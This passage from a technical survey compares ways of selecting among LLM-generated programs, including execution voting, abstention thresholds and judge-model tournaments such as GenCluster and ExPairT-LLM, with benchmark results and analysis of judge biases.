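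| Selection | HumanEval-Java (164) | Defects4J (525) | LiveCodeBench (454) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single model | 122 | 112 | 155 |
| Most similar outputs | 69 | 25 | 103 |
| Least similar outputs | 109 | 129 | 107 |
| Diverse outputs | 127 | 164 | 160 |
| First output from each model | 123 | 97 | 169 |
| Perfect selector | 141 | 205 | 185 |

Consensus did far worse than the best single model on every benchmark. But this is weak evidence against execution voting, because the rule compared the programs' text and never ran them. The ten-attempt format also put consensus at a disadvantage, because the ten most similar outputs were probably near-copies and amounted to almost one guess.

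Selecting for diversity helps only a user who can test several programs, because it gives no way to choose one. It came within 5% of a perfect selector for the five smaller models on HumanEval-Java, but reached only 80% of the possible total for all ten models on Defects4J. On LiveCodeBench, it solved nine fewer problems than taking each model's first output.

### Mixing models and changing the prompt

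Sampling from several models can help if they make different mistakes, but they often make the same ones. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models are both wrong, they would choose the same option a third of the time by chance, but one pair of related Llama models did so 97% of the time. Models agreed more on errors when they had the same developer or architecture, and also when they were more accurate. Mixing models may therefore help less as they improve.

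Gorbett, Shaham and Jana examined how much a mixture gains when its errors are less correlated. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026), they had pairs of models judge whether claims were true. If the two accept false claims at rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, and their errors have correlation $\rho$, the share of false claims that both accept is

$$p_1 p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

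A small classifier read each model's judgement from its internal activations. Pairing models from different families instead of the same family lowered the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of classifier, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

The formula shows why accuracy matters more. If each model accepts 20% of false claims, lowering the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 cuts the share of false claims that both accept from 9.8% to 8.2%. Halving both error rates and leaving the correlation at 0.36 cuts it to 4.2%. Code may benefit more from mixing models, because two wrong programs can differ, while two models that misjudge a true-or-false claim must give the same wrong answer.

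Ravuri and Amarasinghe found that the remaining confident errors generally arose when one model settled on a single flawed reading of the task. A mixture of models tended to disagree in these cases, so their selector returned no program instead of a wrong one. Mixing does not help when all the models misread a task in the same way, as happened on seven HumanEval tasks in the four-model vote described earlier. Even so, *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) points out that multiple versions can still be useful when their failures are correlated.

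Clarifying the prompt can prevent a misreading. On HumanEval, Ravuri and Amarasinghe found four tasks where a wrong program had enough votes to pass their threshold. They added one clarifying sentence to each task, and the model then gave confident, correct answers to all four. But they already knew which tasks had failed and how the model had misread them. A user would have to guess, and might reword the request without removing the ambiguity.

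### Refusing to answer

The small clusters on failed problems are another reason to refuse to answer when agreement is low, as Ravuri and Amarasinghe do with a threshold. In their LiveCodeBench tests, wrong answers dominated when the largest cluster held less than 34% of the programs, and there were no errors when it held more than 57%. With a threshold that allowed 2% errors, the selector answered 36.8% of the tasks. These figures are somewhat optimistic, because they tuned the thresholds on the same tasks and excluded tasks with several valid outputs.

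Ravuri and Amarasinghe also prove that if a behaviour's true share is below the threshold, the chance of accepting it falls exponentially with the number of samples. This doesn't protect against a common misreading. If a model misreads a task the same way in 60% of samples and the threshold is 50%, drawing more samples makes the selector more likely to return the wrong program.

In *Task Abstention for Large Language Models in Code Generation*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) choose the threshold using tasks with trusted tests. For each task they draw a set of programs, count the correct ones and estimate the risk that several attempts would all fail, which is 1 minus pass@k. They set the threshold so that the average risk, counting refused tasks as zero, stays below a limit with 90% confidence. The default limit is 20% for three attempts. For a new task, the model writes 64 programs and 64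 tests. The method drops tests that make many programs crash or produce widely scattered outputs, and refuses the task if no cluster is large enough.

On MBPP with Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, the basic version of this method, without the test filter, met the risk limit by refusing 30% of the tasks. A rule based on the probability the model assigned to its own text had to refuse over 80%. With the filter, many refusals were still unnecessary by the risk criterion, which justified 73.3% of them on HumanEval but only 48.9% on MBPP. The guarantee assumes that new tasks resemble those used to set the threshold. It also limits only average risk, so the method can still accept a wrong answer when the model confidently misreads a task.

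High agreement is a poor guide when a model's errors are consistent. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed 265,000 samples, 50 per case, on hard science questions from GPQA and competition mathematics. On GPQA, the samples agreed strongly in 77% of the recorded cases, and the agreed answer was wrong in 48% of those. The rate may be lower for programs, because GPQA is multiple-choice and its wrong answers can differ in only a few ways. But raising the agreement threshold would do little to catch consistent errors.

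## Ranking clusters with a judge model

A vote fails when a wrong behaviour is more common than the correct one, which is likely on problems the model rarely solves. Samadi and colleagues at NVIDIA designed GenCluster for such problems and tested it on the 2025 IOI. Like a vote, GenCluster runs the programs and clusters them by behaviour. It then uses a judge model to choose which clusters to try first.

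### From 5,000 programs to 50 submissions

The six IOI problems contain 39 subtasks. GenCluster handles each one separately and removes the text about the other subtasks from the problem statement. For each subtask, gpt-oss-120b writes up to 5,000 C++ programs. Each response can run to 120,000 tokens, including the reasoning before the program. GenCluster discards any response that contains no program or a program that does not compile.

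It then runs the remaining programs on 100 generated inputs and sorts them into clusters by behaviour. The judge has no part in this step, so its mistakes can lower a good cluster's rank but can't mix wrong programs into the cluster.

GenCluster represents each cluster by the program with the longest reasoning trace, the text the model wrote while working towards its answer. Every cluster then plays ten matches against randomly chosen clusters. In each match, the judge receives the problem statement, its constraints and the code of the two representatives. The judge is instructed to reason step by step about each program, score both from 0 to 10 and finish by naming A or B as the better one, with no ties allowed. The two programs appear in random order, so each representative comes first in about half of its matches. GenCluster ranks the clusters by their number of wins.

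GenCluster is allowed 50 submissions per problem. It starts with the last subtask, usually the hardest, and submits one program from each cluster in rank order. When it returns to a cluster, it submits the program with the next-longest trace. Once a submission earns full marks on the subtask, GenCluster moves on to another.

With 5,000 programs per subtask, GenCluster scored 446.75 out of 600, about eight points above the gold-medal threshold of 438.3. With 50 programs per subtask, it scored 332.27. The gap between GenCluster's score and a perfect selector's also widened as the pool grew.

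### How a rare correct cluster can win

Suppose 5,000 programs for a subtask include 900 that share one misreading and four that are correct. A vote ranks the 900 first. In the tournament, one program from each of these clusters plays ten matches, regardless of the cluster's size, so the cluster of four can finish first if the judge identifies its program as correct.

The tournament has this ability because it ignores cluster size, but size is often good evidence that an answer is correct. On the short Python tasks described earlier, a judge that sometimes errs could overturn a correct answer that nearly every candidate shares. On the IOI problems, however, ranking the clusters by size did no better than submitting programs at random.

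A judge that reads code may also notice an algorithm that is too slow for the largest inputs. Two programs can give the same outputs on small inputs even if only one of them would finish the official tests in time. Slowness was the most common reason for a wrong majority in the LiveCodeBench failures that Ravuri and Amarasinghe inspected, so noticing it could be an advantage, though Samadi and colleagues did not measure this.

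### The arithmetic of repeated matches

A single verdict can easily be wrong, and repeating the comparison looks like an easy remedy. Suppose a judge picks the better of two programs 70% of the time. If its errors are independent, the chance that it picks the better one in at least three of five comparisons is

$$\sum_{k=3}^{5} \binom{5}{k}\, 0.7^k\, 0.3^{5-k} = 0.309 + 0.360 + 0.168 \approx 0.84.$$

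A tournament is harder to win than a best of five, because the correct cluster has to finish ahead of every wrong one. Suppose there is one correct cluster among 1,000 wrong ones, the judge picks the correct program in 70% of its matches, and it picks at random between two wrong programs. The wrong clusters then win half their matches on average, but some will win more by luck. The table shows roughly where the correct cluster would finish if it won exactly 70% of its matches and ties were broken at random.

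| Matches per cluster | Wins for the correct cluster | Approximate rank |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7 | 114 |
| 20 | 14 | 40 |
| 40 | 28 | 7 |

If errors are independent, going from ten matches to 20 or 40 should move the correct cluster from outside the 50 submissions to well inside them. Samadi and colleagues found that ten matches worked better than one, but going beyond ten barely changed the contest score. A perfect selector would still have scored higher with the same programs. They suggest that the judge may be the limiting factor.

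A judge whose errors repeat would produce this pattern. Suppose it is right every time on 60% of pairs, wrong every time on 20%, and picks at random on the other 20%. It is right in 70% of single comparisons, like the judge above. A best of five is also right only 70% of the time, because extra matches only average out the random picks, which are still right half the time.

Changing the opponent in every match reduces errors that depend on the pairing, but not errors about the program itself. If the largest wrong cluster comes from a misreading of the task that the judge shares, the judge will favour that cluster's program against most opponents. This is a particular risk when the same model generates and judges the programs, as gpt-oss-120b appears to do in GenCluster.

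### Stability and accuracy

Measurements confirm that a judge's errors tend to repeat. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) tested 12 models as reviewers of circuit designs written in the hardware language Verilog. (This is not the Mahmud whose team combined programs from 14 models.) Each of 114 designs came in a correct and a buggy version, confirmed by simulation, and the reviewer saw one version at a time. For three of the models, Mahmud also sampled five verdicts per item and took the majority verdict. Voting never improved accuracy and lowered it by up to 1.3 points, because all five verdicts were identical on 93% to 94% of the items. If a judge were right 90% of the time and its errors were independent, its five verdicts would agree on only 59% of items.

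A judge model can give the same verdict repeatedly without being accurate. Tiwari (2026), in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, had two small open models each score 300 short answers three times on a scale from 0 to 100. Nine people scored the same answers. Llama-3-8B gave the same score all three times for 97.3% of the answers, and Qwen2.5-7B did so for 92.3%. But Llama's scores correlated with the average human score at only 0.275 and Qwen's at 0.340, while the people's scores correlated with one another at 0.967 on average.

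Llama was the steadier judge but the less accurate one, with scores off by 27.7 points on average compared with 18.6 for Qwen. Both tended to be too generous. These are weak judges by current standards, and the answers came from GPT-2, a very small model, so the correlations are little evidence of how well a strong model judges code. Still, the results show that validating a judge requires tasks with known answers, because a judge can give consistent scores when asked the same question again and still be wrong.

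Combining different judges is more likely to cancel errors than repeating one judge. In Mahmud's tests, a majority vote of three models from different companies was right on 97.4% of designs, the same as the best single model. The best trio chosen in hindsight reached 98.2%. The gain is small, at least when one strong judge is available.

### Choosing the representative and counting the wins

Samadi and colleagues tried several variants of GenCluster on the same pools of 5,000 programs per subtask.

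| Method | Representative | Ranking | IOI score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenCluster | Longest trace | Number of wins | 446.75 |
| Average-score variant | Longest trace | Average score from the judge | 441.11 |
| Random-representative variant | Random program | Number of wins | 406.49 |
| Random submissions, no clusters | None | None | 300.10 |
| Longest traces first, no clusters | None | None | 277.36 |

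Choosing the representative at random lowered the score by 40 points, which would have turned the gold medal into a silver. Both versions submitted each cluster's programs in the same order, longest trace first, so the loss must come from how the clusters were ranked. The judge ranks a whole cluster by its representative alone, and programs that gave the same outputs on every test input can still differ in quality. If the representative is slow, hard to follow or has a rare bug that the inputs missed, the better programs in its cluster are ranked low too.

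Samadi and colleagues conclude that within a cluster, programs with longer traces are more likely to be correct. Across the whole pool, however, submitting the programs with the longest traces did worse than submitting programs at random. A long trace can reflect either careful checking or confusion.

Counting wins and averaging the judge's scores gave similar results. They differed by 5.6 points, less than 1% of the total, based on a single pool on six problems.

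The ranking was good but imperfect. For 35 of the 39 subtasks, the best program in the pool was in one of the top 50 clusters. However, the subtasks of a problem share the 50 submissions. With 6.5 subtasks per problem on average, an even split would leave about eight submissions for each, so a cluster ranked fortieth would often be out of reach. In practice, unsolved subtasks can get more than an even share, because the system stops submitting programs for a subtask after solving it.

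### Order, length and style

Many judge models favour a program because of its position in the prompt. Mahmud also showed models the correct and buggy versions of a design side by side, in both orders. Llama 3.3 70B changed its answer on 20 of the 114 pairs when the order changed, mostly picking whichever version came first. Gemini 3.1 Pro picked the correct version in both orders on 98% of the pairs, so the problem is much smaller for strong models.

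GenCluster randomizes the order of the two programs in each match, so the judge's bias toward the first program doesn't systematically favor any cluster, but it still makes the verdicts less accurate. Suppose a judge picks the first program without regard to the code in 20% of matches and is right in 90% of the rest. With random ordering, it is right in $0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.5 = 82\%$ of all matches. Running each match in both orders and counting it only if the verdicts agree would remove more of the bias, but would take twice as many judge calls.

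Judges can also favor answers just because they are longer or better presented. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) cites evidence that judges respond to an answer's verbosity, sentiment and position. But length explains only part of the problem. When Tiwari controlled for answer length, the judges' agreement with people barely changed, going from 0.275 to 0.265 for Llama and from 0.340 to 0.364 for Qwen.

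Superficial features of code can also mislead a judge. In one example from *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover* (Moon, Hwang and colleagues, 2026), a judge correctly rejected a faulty program for counting prime numbers, but accepted it after a comment was added crediting the code to an expert. Telling judges to write test cases before scoring did not protect them from such biases. When the same model wrote both programs in a match, neither is likely to carry a false credit, but one may have more confident comments or tidier names.

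A judge model's verdict on a program can change when the program is rewritten, even if it still does the same thing. *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025) took programs that GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 had rightly judged correct and rewrote them without changing what they did, for example by adding useless code. Even the better model's verdict changed on 21% of the Java programs and 36% of the Python ones. Newer judges are probably steadier, but the result suggests that the choice of representative mattered so much in GenCluster partly because a judge may rate two programs differently even when they behave identically.

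### Preference for its own output

A judge may favour its own text. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), models answered medical questions and then ranked one another's answers. Every judge ranked its own model's answers higher than the other judges did, by 1.22 places on average. Mahmud found a similar pattern when two models graded explanations of hardware bugs. Both graded explanations from their own model family more leniently, and for Claude Sonnet 4.6 the difference reached 9 points.

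Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, argue that earlier tests greatly exaggerated judges' preference for their own answers. They took questions on which a judge's own answer was worse than a rival's and measured how often the judge still voted for its own. They then repeated the test with the judge's answer replaced by an equally bad one from a third model. Votes for the third model's answer can't be self-preference, but they accounted for 89.6% of the apparent bias, which suggests that most of it came from the judges being unsure.

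On MBPP+, Qwen2.5-72B chose its own wrong program over a correct one 25.8% of the time. After comparison with how it judged other models' wrong programs, 10.3 points of that remained as real self-preference. For Llama 3.3 70B, 9.0 of 38.7 points remained, and for several smaller models none did. The individual figures are rough because the larger models failed only 45 to 83 of the tasks, and all the models are a generation or more old.

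Self-preference does little harm in GenCluster because one model writes all the programs, so no candidate has an advantage. It matters more when the pool mixes several models and one of them is also the judge. A more troubling result for tournaments is that a judge often votes for wrong programs, whoever wrote them, on tasks it fails. When correct clusters are rare, it is usually because the model finds the task hard, so a judge of similar ability is likely to be least reliable on the tasks where it could improve most on a vote.

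### Small alterations and false alarms

Whether a judge can tell a correct program from a slightly altered one depends on the judge and the test. On HumanEval-X, which poses the HumanEval tasks in several programming languages, judges that gave each solution a score did well on model-written code but failed to separate correct solutions from minimally altered copies. Scoring solutions by the probability that a model assigned to the code's text separated the altered copies consistently but worked less well on model-written code.

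Models that reason at length before they answer are better judges. On *CodeJudgeBench* (2025), which asks a judge to choose between two responses to a coding task, models without such reasoning scored below 60%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Qwen3-8B, a small reasoning model, beat a 70-billion-parameter model trained specifically to judge.

Missing small alterations no longer looks like the main weakness of current models. Farrag (2026), in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, had six models from six companies review short Python and Java programs, including buggy versions of correct ones. With corrected labels, the models accepted 1.0% of the buggy programs and rejected 3.7% of the correct ones when asked only for a verdict. When also asked to explain and fix the code, they accepted 0.8% and rejected 5.9%. These were familiar benchmark tasks, and longer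 contest programs are probably harder to check.

Mahmud found that bugs in altered copies were easier to catch than natural bugs. On 42 designs that had both kinds, 12 reviewers missed 9 of 504 artificial bugs, each a single changed operator or value, and 28 of 504 natural bugs, which models had made while writing code. A plausible reason is that a model's own bug sits in code that the model wrote to look right. Tournament candidates contain natural bugs, so tests on altered programs can make a judge look better than it will be in a tournament.

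Judges reject correct programs more often than they miss bugs. Eleven of Mahmud's 12 reviewers missed at most 3.5% of the bugs, but the share of correct designs they rejected ranged from 2% to 59%. Some reviewers misapplied the rules of the language or invented requirements that were not in the specification. A selector that asked such a judge to accept or reject each program separately could reject every correct one.

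Comparing two programs avoids part of this problem, because the judge has to choose one however strict it is. Most of the models in Mahmud's study identified the correct version more reliably when they saw both versions together. But each pair had exactly one correct version, and the models could also answer "tie" or "neither". When correct clusters are rare, most GenCluster matches are between two wrong programs, and the judge still has to name a winner, so its choice may depend more on style than on correctness.

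Putting the reasoning before the verdict also reduces false alarms. Mahmud made three models that normally answered briefly write the reason first, which raised their accuracy by 8 points on average. Telling them to trace the design step by step brought no gain if the verdict still came first, because they rarely reversed a verdict they had already written. GenCluster's prompt puts the reasoning first and the scores and verdict last.

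Some apparent false alarms are errors in the benchmark's labels, so a judge can score lower for noticing a bug that the tests miss. Before Farrag corrected the labels, the same reviewers seemed to reject 10.6% of correct programs when asked for only a verdict and 16.0% when also asked for an explanation and fix. Later checks found defects in 79 programs that had passed the first audit of the labels. One of these checks found 39 cases, and in 29 of them a reviewer that rejected the program had named its actual defect.

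### GenCorrect

*Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues, 2026), a successor by several of the same NVIDIA researchers, drops the judge tournament. Its method, GenCorrect, uses the contest's own scores to improve its programs over five rounds. In each round, the model writes up to 200 programs for the whole problem and chooses which subtask to attempt. The system submits ten of them, and the contest returns a score for each subtask.

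The next prompt includes a few of the earlier programs, their scores and the best score so far on every subtask. It also includes instructions to pick a subtask that does not yet have full marks and to use the old programs only as sources of ideas. Five rounds of ten submissions reach the contest's limit of 50.

GenCorrect also chooses its submissions differently. In the standard version it compiles the programs but does not run them. It compares their text by the short runs of tokens they share, and starts with the program that ranks highest on a simple checklist, which rewards complete-looking code. It then keeps adding the program least similar to those already chosen. If $C$ is the set chosen so far, the next program is

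$$\arg\max_{c \notin C}\; \min_{z \in C}\, \left[1 - \text{sim}(c, z)\right].$$

Once the method has picked ten programs, each remaining program joins the group of the one it most resembles. The program in each group that ranks highest on the checklist then goes to the contest. The method aims for variety in order to learn as much as possible from the ten scores.

This method is a weak selector. Ficek and colleagues trained two models for contest programming, a small one called Nano-CC and a large one called Ultra-CC. On the 2025 IOI, Ultra-CC scored 343.9 after the first round, while a perfect selector choosing from 200 of its programs would score about 505. With the contest's feedback, Ultra-CC reached 502.0 after five rounds. Nano-CC rose from 360.6 to 468.2.

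Both final scores are higher than GenCluster's 446.75, and GenCorrect reached them with far fewer programs. It generates up to 1,000 per problem, or 6,000 for the contest, while GenCluster generates up to 195,000. But Ficek and colleagues did not test both methods with the same model, so we can't tell from the scores how much of the improvement came from the method.

Ficek and colleagues ran Ultra-CC live during the 2026 IOI, outside the official ranking but under the contestants' limits on time, submissions and internet access. It scored 535.4 out of 600, above the best human contestant's 498.27 and the gold threshold of 361.12. They brought back part of GenCluster for this run. In the last round, the model wrote 1,000 programs per problem, and the system ran them all on 100 generated inputs. A scoring script that the model had written from the subtasks' rules then ranked the programs and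 chose the final ten. This script replaced the judge, so no model compared the programs in pairs.

The larger last round may not have made much difference. In five later runs with the standard rounds, the score averaged 521.7 and ranged from 495.0 to 545.8, so the live result is within ordinary variation.

GenCorrect depends on a grader that returns scores between rounds, which a programmer with a new task does not have. GenCluster uses the grader only to check whether a subtask is solved. Its ranking needs no grader scores, so a programmer can still use a judge tournament where no grader exists.

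## Asking the judge to compare outputs instead of programs

To choose between two programs by reading them, a judge model has to work out what each one does and then decide which result is right. Running the programs does the first part without error, so the selector can run both on a separating input, one where their outputs differ, and ask the judge which output is correct.

*ExPairT-LLM* (Yuviler and Drachsler-Cohen, 2026) includes a task to find the maximum difference between the pairs in a list. One candidate program subtracts the second number of each pair from the first and returns the largest result. Another returns the largest absolute difference. For the list (3, 5), (1, 7), (3, 10), (1, 2), the first returns −1 and the second returns 7. The judge receives the task, the list and the two outputs, but no code, and answers "Program 1" or "Program 2".

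### Why outputs are easier to judge

Choosing between two outputs is also easier than writing the correct one. *Nexus* (2025) examined the faulty tests that GPT-4.1-nano wrote for seven benchmarks. On every benchmark, the expected output was wrong in about 80% or more of these tests, and the input was wrong in the rest. *Auditing and Decomposing Feedback-Driven Evolution in LLM Test Generation* (2026) reports that two models with 7 and 9 billion parameters predicted the right output only 28% to 59% of the time, even on inputs where all the accepted solutions agreed.

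A judge comparing two outputs can often rule one out without computing the correct answer. For example, if a function should sort a list, an output that is missing an element must be wrong. Outputs also contain no comments or variable names, so they leave less room for the biases that affect judges of code. But a judge that sees only outputs can't tell when an algorithm is too slow for large inputs.

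### ExPairT-LLM step by step

ExPairT-LLM starts with a task, a set of candidates (usually 25) and a few inputs, which the user or a model supplies.

1. It runs every candidate on the inputs and puts those with identical outputs in the same cluster.
2. For every pair of clusters, it shows the judge both sets of outputs and asks which fits the task better. The preferred cluster gets a point, and the cluster with the most points wins.
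3. It pairs the first program in the winning cluster with each of the others. The judge reads both programs and looks for a valid input on which they differ.
4. If the judge proposes an input, ExPairT-LLM runs both programs on it. If their outputs match, it ignores the proposal and moves on to the next pair. If they differ, it splits the winning cluster by its programs' outputs on the new input and returns to step 2 with only those programs.
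5. If no proposal holds up, it returns the first program in the cluster.

Step 2 scores clusters by Copeland's method, a voting system from 1951 that compares every pair of candidates and elects the one with the most wins. GenCluster gives each cluster only ten matches because it may have thousands of clusters, but 25 programs form few enough clusters to compare every pair. As in GenCluster, a cluster's size doesn't affect its score.

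Yuviler and Drachsler-Cohen illustrate the method with four programs that should return the length of a string. On the input "Banana", two of them return 6, one returns 5 and one returns 4. The judge compares 6 with 5, 6 with 4 and 5 with 4. It has to pick a winner between 5 and 4 even though both are wrong, but 6 wins both of its comparisons, so its cluster advances.

That cluster contains a correct program, `return len(s)`, and a wrong one, `return 6`. When asked whether they are equivalent, the judge proposes the input "Apple". The programs return 5 and 6, so the proposal is valid and the cluster splits. The judge picks 5, and ExPairT-LLM returns `len(s)`. A vote among the four programs would also have chosen 6 on "Banana", but it could not have separated the two programs in the cluster.

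### What the method guarantees with a perfect judge

ExPairT-LLM always returns a correct program if the judge never makes a mistake, at least one candidate is correct, and every candidate is deterministic and finishes on every input. Under these conditions, the cluster with the correct program wins all its comparisons, so it always advances. If it also contains a wrong program, the first program in the cluster cannot be equivalent to both, so it must differ from at least one of them. The judge finds this difference and the cluster splits. Each split leaves fewer programs, so the process must end.

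The argument also requires each input to have only one right output. If a task accepts several, a wrong program may give a valid answer that differs from the correct program's on the inputs tried so far. The judge could reasonably prefer either answer, so it might discard the correct program. The method still has an advantage over voting on such tasks. Because cluster size doesn't count, correct programs that split into several small clusters can still beat a larger cluster with a bug.

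### What happens when the judge makes mistakes

Yuviler and Drachsler-Cohen also work out how often the correct cluster wins with an imperfect judge. Suppose it faces $n$ wrong clusters and wins each comparison with probability $p > 0.5$, while comparisons between wrong clusters are coin flips. If the judge's answers are independent, then for any whole number $j$ from 1 to $n-1$, the probability that the correct cluster has the top score is at least

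$$\left[\sum_{k=j+2}^{n}\binom{n}{k}p^k(1-p)^{n-k}\right]\left[1-\frac{n}{2^{n-1}}\sum_{k=j+1}^{n-1}\binom{n-1}{k}\right].$$

The left bracket is the chance that the correct cluster wins at least $j+2$ comparisons. The right bracket is a lower limit on the chance that no wrong cluster wins more than $j$ times against other wrong clusters. A wrong cluster can get only one more win, by beating the correct one, so $j+2$ wins are enough for the correct cluster to finish first. With $p = 0.9$ and 25 wrong clusters, the best choice of $j$ gives a bound of about 0.89.

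The tournament protects less against the judge's mistakes when there are few clusters. With one wrong cluster, a single comparison decides the result, so the correct cluster wins with probability $p$. On HumanEval, OpenAI's o1-mini as the judge chose the right outputs 87% of the time for programs by CodeLlama and 96% for programs by DeepSeek-Coder. With two wrong clusters and $p = 0.87$, the correct cluster wins about 79% of the time, with ties broken at random.

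The independence assumption is doubtful. Yuviler and Drachsler-Cohen defend it by pointing out that the judge answers each question in a separate call, with no memory of the others. But separate calls to one judge often repeat the same mistake, as the tests of repeated verdicts showed.

A second formula covers the search for differences within the winning cluster. Suppose $d$ of its $m$ programs are wrong. Let $u$ be the chance that the judge finds an input separating a right program from a wrong one, and $v$ the chance that it separates two wrong ones. The chance that it finds at least one difference is

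$$\frac{m-d}{m}\left[1-(1-u)^d\right]+\frac{d}{m}\left[1-(1-u)^{m-d}(1-v)^{d-1}\right].$$

The first term covers the case where the first program in the cluster is right, and the second covers the case where it is wrong. On HumanEval, $u$ was 0.72 for CodeLlama's programs and 0.61 for DeepSeek-Coder's.

Suppose $u = 0.61$ and one program in a cluster of ten is wrong. The judge finds the difference about 65% of the time, and a miss does little harm because the first program is then almost certainly right. If nine of the ten instead share one bug, the judge still finds a difference about 65% of the time, but a miss nearly always returns a buggy program. The check is therefore least reliable when the inputs fail to separate programs that share a common bug from a rare correct one.

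### B4, the strongest earlier baseline

Yuviler and Drachsler-Cohen compare their method with CodeT and with B4, which also chooses among programs using model-written tests that may be wrong. In *B4*, Chen, Hong and colleagues (2024) start from a table of which programs pass which tests. They assume that a correct program passes every correct test and fails every wrong one. They also assume that a wrong program passes correct tests with one unknown probability and wrong tests with another. The shares of correct programs and correct tests are also unknown.

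B4 estimates the probability that each group of programs passing the same tests is correct, given the whole table. It averages over plausible values of the four unknowns, which produces the four Beta functions that give the method its name. One of its main assumptions is that wrong programs rarely pass wrong tests. On tasks with both correct and wrong candidates, three versions of B4 improved on CodeT's score by a relative 6.1% to 7.5% on average. Where fewer than half the candidates were correct, the gain was 10.1% to 12.0%.

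Calculating more precisely from the same table doesn't seem to help. *When Exact Inference Changes Code Selection* (Cai, 2026) computed each program's exact probability of being correct under B4's model. At the default settings, this changed no selections in 2,421 comparisons on one set of tables or in 4,035 on another. To do better, a selector needs different starting assumptions or new evidence, and ExPairT-LLM gets new evidence by questioning a judge.

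### Results on HumanEval, MBPP and APPS

Five older models generated the candidates for HumanEval and MBPP, and only Codex generated them for APPS. The table gives the pass@1 percentage for each dataset, averaged over the models.

| Dataset | Single answer | CodeT | B4 | ExPairT-LLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 44.9 | 67.6 | 72.5 | 91.6 |
| MBPP | 50.0 | 75.4 | 77.6 | 81.8 |
| APPS | 25.8 | 50.2 | 54.3 | 81.4 |

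Averaged over the 11 combinations of dataset and model, ExPairT-LLM scored 13.0 percentage points above B4 and 16.6 above CodeT. Yuviler and Drachsler-Cohen write these point differences with a per cent sign. The advantage was smallest on MBPP, where ExPairT-LLM and B4 tied at 84.4% on programs generated by Codex.

The scores leave out every task on which all the candidates were correct or none were. Chen, Hong and colleagues did the same, because all selectors do equally well on such tasks. A perfect selector would therefore score 100%, and the gains on the full benchmarks would be smaller. If half the tasks were left out, a 13-point gain on the rest would be 6.5 points overall.

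The comparison also favours ExPairT-LLM because it used stronger models. CodeT and B4 used tests written by the same older models that wrote the programs, while ExPairT-LLM took its inputs from GPT-4o and used o1-mini as its judge.

Yuviler and Drachsler-Cohen also removed each type of question in turn, on HumanEval only, which gives a fairer measure of what the judge adds. Without the search for differences within the winning cluster, the average score fell by 7.7 points, to about 84%. Without the comparison of outputs, the selector took the largest cluster at each step, and the score fell by 24.6 points, to about 67%. This is below B4's score, so the judge's choice between outputs accounts for most of the gain. The second drop would probably be smaller with stronger models, since the most common behaviour of these older models was often wrong.

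### Results with reasoning models

In another experiment, the same model wrote ten candidates and five inputs per task and also acted as the judge. Compared with the model's first answer, ExPairT-LLM raised the score on LiveCodeBench from 66.7% to 95.8% with o1-mini, from 55.7% to 88.4% with DeepSeek-R1, and from 71.4% to 92.9% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. On 150 APPS tasks, the gain was 36.5 points with o1-mini, 16.2 with Gemini, and 8.0 with DeepSeek-R1.

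These figures probably leave out the same kinds of task. Another team measured 76.5% for single answers from o1-mini on a version of LiveCodeBench with 511 problems, the same number used here. Removing the tasks that o1-mini always solves would explain the lower 66.7%. The experiment didn't test any other selector, so we can't tell how much of the gain a simple vote would have achieved.

### S\* and inputs made for each pair

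The team that measured o1-mini's 76.5% had already combined execution with a judge in *S\*: Test Time Scaling for Code Generation* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2025). The method, S\*, first draws 16 programs and revises each one for up to two rounds, using the results of the tests that come with the problem. A model then writes inputs, and S\* clusters the revised programs by their outputs on those inputs.

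For every pair of clusters, S\* takes one program from each and has a model write new inputs to tell them apart. It runs both programs and gives the results to a judge, which picks the better program. S\* then answers with a random program from the cluster with the most wins. ExPairT-LLM uses the same inputs for all the clusters in a round and writes new ones only to test the winning cluster. S\* doesn't check whether the programs in its winning cluster are equivalent.

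On LiveCodeBench, S\* scored higher than majority voting, which picked a program from the largest cluster. With GPT-4o mini, a single answer scored 40.9%, majority voting 46.6% and S\* 61.3%. With o1-mini, the scores were 76.5%, 81.6% and 85.3%. But the voting baseline had no debugging stage, so part of S\*'s lead came from better candidates, not from its selector.

Li, Cao and colleagues also compared selectors on a later set of LiveCodeBench problems, giving each selector the same eight revised programs per task. Each selector first removed programs that failed the public tests. The table gives pass@1 in per cent, with one column for each model that wrote the programs.

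| Selector | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | GPT-4o mini | QwQ-32B-Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public tests, then random pick | 42.3 | 54.6 | 54.1 | 64.3 |
| Most generated tests passed | 42.3 | 57.8 | 55.2 | 65.9 |
| Plain judge | 42.3 | 55.5 | 56.3 | 68.6 |
| S\* | 44.5 | 58.3 | 57.3 | 69.7 |

S\* averaged 57.5%, about 2 points more than a plain judge that compared programs without running them. It was ahead with all four models, by 1.0 to 2.8 points, but the team ran each experiment only once. The team also states that generated tests did no better than public tests alone, and its table lists an average of 53.1% for generated tests. But the mean of the four scores above is 55.3%, 1.5 points better than public tests alone. The comparison did not include majority voting.

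He and colleagues came closer to that comparison by running S\* without public tests, which they called SkyCoder. It scored below majority voting with four of seven models. With Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, voting scored 50.8% and SkyCoder 46.1%. One reason may be that each model served as its own judge, and most of the models were weak. The result is also hard to interpret because they describe SkyCoder's scoring as counting matching outputs, whereas in S\* the judge picks the winner.

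### Strong judges can read programs too

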